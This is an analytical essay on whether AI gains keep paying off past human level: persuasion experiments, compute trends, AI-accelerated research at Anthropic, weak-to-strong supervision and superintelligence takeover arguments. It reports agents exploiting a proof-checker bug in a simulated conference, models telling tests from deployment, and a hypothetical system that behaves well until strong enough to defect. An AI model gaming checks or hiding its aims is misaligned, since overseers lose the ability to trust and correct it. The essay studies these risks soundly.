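| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
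| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best performer would get £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their average shift rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

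The AI lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under these limits, it made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups of people and machines, the average number of claims explained about 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. False claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones.

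This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because message for message the AI showed no rhetorical skill that a champion debater lacks. But they had said that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, and here it accounts for the whole difference. They did allow for something like this, since they weren't sure how to treat minor human limits such as limited patience. An advantage from speed still counts, though, because the people in the experiment changed their minds regardless of where the advantage came from.

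The study doesn't test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. Its closest test was the fourth experiment, in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised an earlier test in which people gave up £20, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. The fourth experiment asked for a much smaller sacrifice. People asked to hand over their savings, or to give an AI access to a company's servers, have far more reason to stop and think.

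However, self-interest protects people only as far as they can check what they hear, since a fraudster usually misleads victims about what is in their interest. People in the experiments could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims. The correlation between the share of false claims and the feeling that the other party had lied was only 0.05.

The effects also faded. When the researchers asked again, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations disappeared in less than five months. One conversation could therefore influence a vote held the next day but would have little effect on one held a year later. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

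The study compared the AI with individual experts who had no AI help during the conversation. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that canvassers could not send an AI's words as their own. A canvasser who could do so might match the AI, but that would not protect the person being persuaded. For safety, the relevant experiment would give the target an AI, perhaps one that checks each claim as it arrives. That would be a fairer test of whether people with AI help can resist persuasion.

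### Software flaws and mathematics

A search for flaws in a program has no limit like the 0.21 in the forecasting example, because a flaw either exists or doesn't, and an attacker can test it by trying it. Genewein and colleagues report that an AI found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that its many programmers had left in place, even with automated tools. The AI did better than the programmers had, but the comparison is uneven because nobody had paid a human team to put the same effort into the search. An outsider would also need to get an account on the machine before using one of these flaws.

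How much power such ability brings depends on who has it. Genewein and colleagues expect both attackers and defenders to use far more AI because it is cheap. If defenders find and repair flaws first, the same ability leaves attackers with fewer to exploit. Greater ability would not help an attacker exploit a program with no flaws, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that programmers have begun to verify AI-written code with mathematical proofs. However, few organisations run only verified code, and attackers can bypass it with a persuasive message to an employee.

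Mathematics is the clearest case of continuing returns. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, along with many others. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #189*, puts the average at three hours of computing per question. Nobody who has tried an open problem has solved it, whatever tools they had, so a correct solution surpasses the past efforts of a whole field, not just those of one expert. But those efforts range from a century of work by hundreds of people on some famous problems to a few weeks by a handful of specialists on others. OpenAI also chose which solutions to release, and those without a computer-checked proof may contain mistakes.

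Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by Claude and by an OpenAI system. This hypothesis is the conjecture that, for a certain family of logic puzzles, the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, whatever method one uses. If one of the refutations is correct, most computer scientists were wrong about this limit. Even a correct refutation would not necessarily provide a fast way to solve the puzzles.

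People are also still active in the field. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a November report that a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, while working with Claude. The mathematician also claimed to have proved a more general version, and on the same day someone else announced a proof of that version made without AI. Announced proofs still need to be checked. If both hold up, the general version will have been proved both with and without AI at about the same time, which would tell us little about what AI can do alone.

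### Superhuman specialists

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people mostly on work that people already do. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, think much of the benefit lies outside that work. Their proposed goal, *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, is a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. A system doesn't need to be good at everything at once, and they expect the best results from many specialized systems, with one AI for protein folding, for example, and another for folding laundry.

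Their main theoretical argument is the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. A system with fixed resources must also divide them among tasks, and training on one task can make it worse at another. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including an enormous number with no pattern. Real tasks have a lot in common. Careful reading, for example, helps with law, medicine and software, so a general system may learn each of them faster than a specialist that starts from nothing.

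Forecasting gives a rough idea of how much specialisation helps. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good set of specialised research and checking steps improves a bot as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Astral Codex Ten puts general models about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. This lead is useful, but the specialised systems run on general language models, so they depend on progress in those models. The persuaders in the Hackenburg experiments were also general models, and only their instructions were specialised.

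Goldfeder and colleagues argue more convincingly that human performance is a poor guide to where the gains end. They expect specialist AI systems to be most valuable where human judgement is weak, such as in statistical problems with very many variables. Even trained people fall far short of the best possible performance on such problems. But the paper doesn't settle how to decide which tasks count as useful, and without that, nobody can say how much of the economy or politics consists of tasks where the gains would be large.

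### Where more ability still pays

Returns to ability appear to flatten in forecasts of public events a few months ahead. The best bots, a team of professionals and, on another test, the market price all finish within the margin of error of their closest rivals. But a system that forecasts no more accurately than its rivals can still give its users more power if it is cheaper and faster. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch offers one for a few dollars in ten minutes, according to Hindustan Times. For the price of one human forecast, a government or a hedge fund could ask more than a thousand questions. Scale matters in fraud too. If a trick works on one person in 10,000, a gang that manages 200 conversations a day finds a victim about every 50 days. An equally skilled system that manages a million conversations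 a day finds a hundred victims daily.

Mathematics and the search for software flaws show no such flattening yet. Persuasion is in between, since AI's advantage over experts came from speed and mostly wore off within months. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right to doubt that every task is like chess, but they underestimated how much speed can add. They would probably not regard a failed prediction as fatal to their thesis, because in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they describe its core as the account of how AI affects society, not any particular effect.

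The clearest gains may come from mathematics and software because answers in those fields are easy to check. Easy checking lets developers train a system far beyond human level and lets outsiders measure the result. Nobody can quickly check a ten-year plan for a company or a country. The lack of superhuman results in such planning could mean that people are already near the limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, or only that developers and evaluators have not had enough feedback to find out.

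## Routes past human level and what could block them, 2026

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which would exceed human ability in nearly all fields. By their standard, it must also outperform large organisations of experts. Developers can follow all four routes at once, and progress on one can speed up the others. Genewein and colleagues also list seven obstacles, with a possible way to overcome each, and leave open whether any obstacle would stop progress or only slow it.

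### Four routes

The most familiar route is to keep adding compute and data, since performance has improved fairly predictably with both. If thinking is largely a search through possible explanations and plans, more compute allows a wider search. But unguided search quickly exhausts any computer's power, so strong chess programs rely on learned estimates of which moves are worth examining. Genewein and colleagues expect more compute to help a given design only up to a point, because the assumptions that make its learning efficient also limit what it can learn.

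Even if individual systems never got beyond the median person, continued growth in compute would let developers run millions or billions of copies, each much faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues think this scale might be enough for superintelligence and find it hard to argue that it would fall short.

Developers could also find new methods. Today's models mostly stop learning once training ends, so researchers are trying to give them lasting memory and the ability to keep learning while in use. Genewein and colleagues regard these as extensions of the present approach, and they think AGI will need some such extensions. A break from that approach might involve chips that work like neurons, or a way to learn from far less data. Nobody can forecast when such a break will come.

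A third possibility is a large group of AI agents that divides up a problem the way a research institute does. Developers might design such a group, or it might grow out of a market where AI agents buy and sell services. An AI chief executive could in a sense talk to every employee, so an AI company would need fewer layers of management than a human one.

Human organisations also benefit because their members know different things, which may not be true of copies of one model. Suppose *n* copies each estimate some quantity with a typical error of *s*, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is

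$$s\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

Averaging the answers of 100 copies of an AI cuts the typical error by 90% if the copies' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the error by only 29%, and a billion copies would cut it by barely more. Groups of copies should therefore gain most on work they can split up, such as searching a large program for flaws, and least on judgements that every copy gets wrong in the same way.

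The last route is recursive self-improvement, and Genewein and colleagues compare its three forms with the ways people became more capable. AI can write better code and chip designs for its successors, much as genes carry the design of a brain. It can produce proofs, tools and worked solutions for the next model to learn from, as people pass on culture. AI agents can also specialise, just as Einstein could work on general relativity because other people grew his food. Specialising frees resources that the group can spend on more specialists.

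DeepMind's game program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go solely by training on data it generated, with no change to its design. It searched for better moves than its first guess and trained on what it found, so its first guesses kept improving. But most work has no equivalent of the rules that determine who has won a game of Go.

### Ten billion times in a decade

Compute helps on all four routes. Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast effective compute grows by multiplying three yearly trends:

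$$1.5\times 2.5\times 3=11.25\approx 10.$$

Each year, the compute that a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and the compute that algorithms need for the same result falls to a third. If effective compute grew tenfold every year for a decade, a developer could then run ten billion copies of an AI system for every copy it can run today, which is more copies than there are people.

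The first two trends multiply to 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in compute for the largest training runs of the past decade. The trends are not equally likely to continue.

The hardware trend has held for six decades, but ten more years of it would bring only a 58-fold gain. For the spending trend to continue over the same period, spending would have to grow about 9,500-fold. A company that spends $10 billion on AI hardware this year would have to spend $95 trillion in the tenth year, most of the world economy's current annual output. The spending trend will end within the decade unless AI makes the economy many times larger.

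Algorithms would contribute a factor of 59,000. Estimates of the yearly gain range from threefold to about sixfold, so this factor could be much larger. Researchers measure the gain by how much less computing power they need to repeat an old result, such as the 2012 score of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Repeating an old result with less computing power doesn't necessarily lead to a new ability. The trends also depend on each other, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running bigger experiments, which cost money.

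| What happens over the decade | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| All three trends hold | 30 billion times |
| Spending stops growing after five years | 330 million times |
| Spending never grows | 3.4 million times |
| Spending stops growing and algorithms stop improving after five years | 1.4 million times |
| Only hardware improves | 58 times |

(The top row is three times the published figure because Genewein and colleagues round 11.25 down to 10.) Effective compute would still grow more than a millionfold if spending never grew, or if any two of the three trends stopped after five years. That much growth would make today's most expensive AI work cheap, a change Genewein and colleagues call *cognitive industrialization*.

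The effect of this extra compute on ability is much less certain. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, tenfold yearly growth in compute brings steady progress of one step a year. If ability grows in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues think either outcome, or anything in between, is possible.

### What could stand in the way

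Developers may run out of good text to train on later this decade. Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can get worse. But a model can use extra computation to improve an answer, and developers can train the next model on the improved version. They can also collect data from simulations and from AI agents that practise a task. These substitutes work best where the results can be checked, so a shortage of data would probably hurt most where checking is hard, as in long-term planning.

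The supply of money, electricity and chips may also grow too slowly. Revenue from AI can fund some of the growth, and better algorithms reduce how much of each is needed. There is also an engineering problem that money doesn't directly solve, because chips spend more of their time moving data as models grow, so each added chip does less useful work.

Large neural networks may have faults that no amount of training removes. Genewein and colleagues mention that models invent facts and that instructions hidden in a document can easily hijack them. All the faults they list are less severe in newer models, but it isn't clear that they will disappear. If they don't, researchers will need a different approach, and even AI below human level could help them look for it.

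Genewein and colleagues describe a more unusual obstacle, which they call the abstraction barrier. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, argues that today's systems recombine concepts people have already formed and cannot discover basic new ones. A model trained on as much text as today's models, but all of it from before Newton, seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity without the ideas of calculus, gravitation and electromagnetism.

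The example is less decisive than it sounds, because no single person in 1600 could have done it either, and it took a society centuries of experiments. Large groups of AI agents might do the same if they could test their ideas on the world, although waiting for experiments would slow them down. If Lerchner is right, individual systems might stay near human level while large groups of them go well beyond it.

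Evaluation becomes a problem once a system does work that people can't judge. Developers improve a system by rewarding good results, so the system can exploit any error in the scoring. In a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheats.

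Paglieri and colleagues think that such objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to impose penalties or call in the experimenters. Those powers would help only if the objectors were hard to persuade or recruit. Models are also getting better at recognising tests. METR's Spanish-language research notes, *Notas de investigación*, describe a November 2026 study of 19 tests of a model's conduct and 36 tests of its ability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. This obstacle may endanger people more than it slows development, since a developer that can't tell whether a system has improved may release it anyway.

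Governments or developers might also deliberately slow AI down after an accident or a public backlash. Competition between companies and between countries discourages this, because those that slow down risk falling behind. Regulation in one country may also just move the work to another. Unlike the other obstacles, this one depends on what people decide, so we can't predict how strong it will be by measuring AI.

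### When AI does the research

The remaining obstacle is that research gets harder as a field matures, because people find the easy ideas first. Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping chips improving at their usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that a developer could start 18 times as many digital researchers within hours by taking computers off other work, or wait a little over a year for effective compute to grow that much. But those researchers would also use up the easy ideas sooner, so the outcome depends on whether their added work outweighs the growing difficulty.

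Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a new paper on this question in July 2026, according to METR. They asked whether the feedback could be strong enough for progress to go on accelerating by itself. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many digital researchers. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one. If *T* is the time a doubling takes, then

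$$\frac{T_{\text{next}}}{T_{\text{last}}}=\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}.$$

When *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, and when *r* is below 1, each comes later. If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
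| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 26 months |

At an *r* of 1.5, the model also implies infinitely many doublings within 29 months. No real process can do that, so *r* would have to fall or something else would have to run short before then.

The history of chips shows that research can get harder while *r* stays well above 1. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times in forty years. Meanwhile, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is just over four doublings, so *r* was nearly 5. That didn't cause an explosion, because better chips did not do the research.

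For AI software, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency is about 1.6 doublings. If research effort doubled each year, *r* was about 1.6; if it tripled, *r* was 1; and if it quadrupled, *r* was 0.8. No good public measure of research effort exists, since it includes both researchers' work and the computers they use for experiments. The past trend therefore fits both a loop that speeds up and one that slows down.

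The model also leaves out those experiments. Suppose research depends equally on digital researchers and on compute for experiments, so that doubling only the researchers multiplies research by √2. If the compute for experiments stays fixed, *r* has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. At an *r* of 1.5, each doubling takes 12% longer than the last. If researchers and experiments are poor substitutes, as in the pessimistic case for remote work and other labour, the rate of research has a hard limit. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal shares, even an unlimited number of digital researchers would at most double it.

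Better software can ease this limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs. But some ideas show their value only in very large models, and testing those ideas still takes a lot of compute. In 2025 Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how well research labour can replace compute. They found that the two are substitutes in one version of their model, but that each needs the other in the version that accounts for the growing size of the largest models.

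### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that acceleration is unlikely to last until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks the opposing claim is strong enough to need strong evidence, and that its defenders haven't supplied it. Good ideas get harder to find, which in the simple model means *r* may be low or fall. One slow stage, such as building a chip factory, can hold up an otherwise fast process. Transistors can't get much smaller than a few atoms, and computers need energy. Thorstad also expects intelligence to grow more slowly than the hardware and software behind it. In chess, for example, computing power had to grow exponentially for ratings to rise steadily.

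The chess example is weaker than it looks, because a steady rise in ratings means an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The other objections are good reasons to expect growth to level off. Genewein and colleagues agree that it normally does in finite systems, but they don't know where it would level off for AI.

Even if Thorstad is right about the long run, progress could still be very fast for a while. Suppose *r* is 0.7, so the loop eventually slows down, but automation makes the next doubling of efficiency take a tenth as long as it does now. At threefold growth a year, efficiency currently doubles every seven and a half months. The next eight doublings would make software 256 times as efficient in about 21 months instead of five years, and the ninth would be the first to take longer than a doubling does today. Thorstad is arguing against a claim about machines vastly beyond us,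 and passing human level may take far less progress than that.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of the year. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. They suggest that people who expect AGI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

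However, Claude's share of the work does not directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public wording was accurate, but it suggested a speedup further below two than Anthropic's own numbers did.

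METR also sent staff to Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a shortened version of their findings, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to the passages that Zvi quotes, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

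The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

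The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Zvi concedes that the public models alone can be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate, but he thinks the internal models rule out that reading.

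METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025. If the 80% figure is right, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, instead of 1.9 times.

This effect is larger than it may seem. METR had considered a marked acceleration surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends partly on growing compute. If half of the earlier progress came from more compute and half from better ideas, and the contribution from compute stayed the same, then the contribution from ideas had to grow 2.8-fold for the total to grow 1.9-fold.

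Part of the change could instead come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. One good idea can speed up progress for a time, whether a person or an AI had it. METR's baseline period already includes the first year of reasoning models, so they are unlikely to explain all of the later rise. But METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

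### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than these. In informal polls, those who used its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these estimates very little weight because employees made them with little thought, and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because people are poor at estimating such gains.

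Anthropic's staff also merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, METR's Thomas Kwa uses this figure to argue that, on standard economic assumptions, coding tools alone make each researcher more than twice as productive. For example, if research depends equally on code and on everything else, and each can partly make up for the other, eight times as much code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8.

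Others at METR disagree with Kwa. One commenter on his post says that his team now tests more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Another considers the case where code is useless without a matching amount of other work. If that other work took half of a researcher's time before AI, and no code goes to waste, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that code can partly replace other work, as Kwa supposes, or that much of the extra code adds little.

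A public contest gives a rough check from outside the companies. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR then let six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend. AI agents have so far made only small contributions. But the record was already highly optimised, so further gains were hard to find, and Anthropic's best internal models are much newer than the ones tested.

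More recent tests may not settle the matter either. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### One speed-up or a lasting loop

People still direct the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details would help other developers go faster, but accepted that redacting them makes METR's work harder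 to check.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

If METR's estimate is right, a doubling of the pace is strong evidence that AI can contribute to its own development, but it doesn't show whether *r* is above 1. A company that gives every researcher a capable assistant gets a large one-time gain whatever *r* is. In a self-reinforcing loop, the pace would keep rising after AI had taken over nearly all the work it could do, even if the supply of chips stopped growing. Anthropic is a long way from that level of automation, and it is still adding compute.

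METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the 11 weeks. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, so outsiders can't use it to estimate *r* or to find out how much the company's research depends on compute for experiments.

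## Why some safety analysts fear systems beyond human level more, 2023 to 2026

If AI speeds up its own development, people may have little time between the first human-level systems and ones far beyond that level. How much this matters for safety depends on whether greater ability brings new dangers, since many copies of a human-level system might already be able to overpower humanity.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the standard account of those new dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of MIRI, warned a wide audience about them in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that whoever builds superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to stop companies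 from building AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once.

Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which released the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do this safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The Statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. The signatories the institute lists include eight Nobel laureates, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The Statement names several fears, from the loss of civil liberties to human extinction, but doesn't argue for them. The arguments come from the books and essays, and a person can accept some and reject others.

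### Work that people cannot judge

Developers train chatbots partly by asking people to compare answers and then rewarding the kind of answer people prefer. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works only as far as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Its human supervisors couldn't tell whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run, or whether the assistant answered questions about it honestly. Their ratings would then reward work that looked good to them, even if it was faulty or unsafe.

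Speed would also make superintelligent systems harder to supervise. Aguirre expects them to run hundreds of times faster than people. If a system thinks 200 times as fast as a person, a supervisor who reviews its work each morning has 200 days' worth of human thought to read.

Aguirre concludes that such a system would be inherently uncontrollable, because we can't control something we can neither understand nor predict. This is too strong, because people can sometimes check work they don't understand. Patients rarely understand what a surgeon does, but they can look at the results and ask other surgeons. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm a proof that no person could follow. Not understanding the work matters most when its results come late, when nobody can measure them, or when the worker has a reason to mislead. Judging whether a powerful system would turn on its owners is one of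 these cases.

### GPT-2 teaches GPT-4

In 2023 no superhuman general system existed, so Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tested the problem by analogy. They put a weak AI model in the place of the human supervisor:

1. They trained a small model on the correct answers to a task.
2. This model labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained a much larger model on its labels.
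3. They also trained the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the weak teacher and the well-taught student the badly taught student had closed:

$$\text{performance gap recovered}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong}-\text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak}}.$$

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right, and the large model gets 90% right when trained on correct labels. If the large model gets 75% right when trained on the teacher's labels instead, it has recovered half of the gap. If it only learns to copy the teacher, it also scores 60% and recovers none of the gap.

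The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | With the best method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | about half, with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 | nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | from almost none with the smallest teachers to over 40% with teachers close in size | higher, especially for the largest students |
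| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | about 10%, and almost never above 20% | somewhat higher, but far from the full gap |

On the language questions, the best method rewarded the student for answering confidently even when it disagreed with its teacher. In chess, Burns and colleagues used a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one. No method worked well on all three tasks.

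The student can beat its teacher because it has already learned a lot from text, and the labels mostly teach it which part of that knowledge to use. But the results were worst for predicting human preferences, the task closest to real oversight because developers use such predictions in RLHF. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy tended to rise at first and then fall as the student began to learn the teacher's mistakes. Stopping training at the right moment would have helped, but finding that moment requires the correct answers, which the supervisors of a superhuman system wouldn't have.

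Supervising a superhuman system may be harder than the experiment was. GPT-4 was trained on plenty of text by people who could do these tasks well, but no text by superhuman authors exists to train a future system. A future system will also know in detail how people judge things, so it might copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied GPT-2's. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did.

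Later theory supports the main points. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that a strong student model is limited mainly by its weaker teacher and by what the training rewards, and that too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student worse. Under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

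Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) later compared Claude with human researchers on the same problem, using a pair of small models. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, neither of which they had practised on. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model it sells, it found no statistically significant improvement. That trial tested one idea with a simple scoring method, so it isn't strong evidence that the approach fails on large models, but it is a reason not to take the 97% as a sign that the problem is nearly solved.

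### A lead that rivals cannot close

Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. He thought one project might gain such a lead if its AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it before any rival could catch up.

The size of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If software efficiency triples every year, the leader's software is about 1.3 times as efficient as its rival's. If AI-driven research made efficiency double every month, the leader's software would be eight times as efficient. The argument for a decisive advantage therefore relies heavily on recursive self-improvement, and it also assumes that rivals can't steal or copy the leader's methods.

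Aguirre thinks even the prospect of such an advantage is dangerous, because a major power might go to war to stop an adversary from getting it. He also doubts that the winner would keep it, since he expects superhuman AI to absorb power from its owners. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, puts less weight on AI escaping control. He thinks the basic danger is that superintelligence would give power to whoever uses it and make dangerous technologies much easier to create. If he is right, a perfectly obedient superintelligence would still be dangerous, and research that makes AI more obedient could increase the danger by speeding up development.

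Critics usually reply that ability doesn't automatically bring control over resources. A superintelligence would need chips, electricity and factories that people own, and Narayanan and Kapoor propose limiting the power of capable systems by restricting what they can access. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* goes further, arguing that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, one whose aims conflict with ours. A review in Lawfare says Yudkowsky and Soares leave some questions open, including whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

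This is a good reply to the idea that power follows from intelligence alone. Software that is eight times as efficient doesn't give its owner eight times as many soldiers. The reply is weaker where the contest is mostly between software systems. Genewein and colleagues expect today's AI abilities to become a cheap commodity, except in adversarial situations, where people may need the most capable model available. Owners also give AI systems access to money, code and equipment because that makes the systems more useful. A company that refused would be safer, but it might lose business to one that didn't.

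### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares see the central difficulty as "the gap between before and after", in a passage quoted in Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their account, an AI can at first neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, so developers can test and correct it, but later it can do both. The book's online resources, which *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* reproduces in part, add that whatever developers achieve before that change has to carry over to the conditions after it.

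Test statistics can't show that a system beyond human level is safe. If a system passes 10,000 tests chosen at random from the situations it will face, we can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 0.03% of them. That could still mean 300,000 failures in a billion tasks. More importantly, the calculation doesn't cover situations unlike the tests, and no safe test can include a real opportunity to take over the world. Bostrom described a system with bad aims that behaves well while it is weak, so that people won't change it, and stops behaving well when it is strong enough. All its early results would be excellent. Such a system would have to plan far ahead and hide its intentions, and nobody has shown that training usually produces one.

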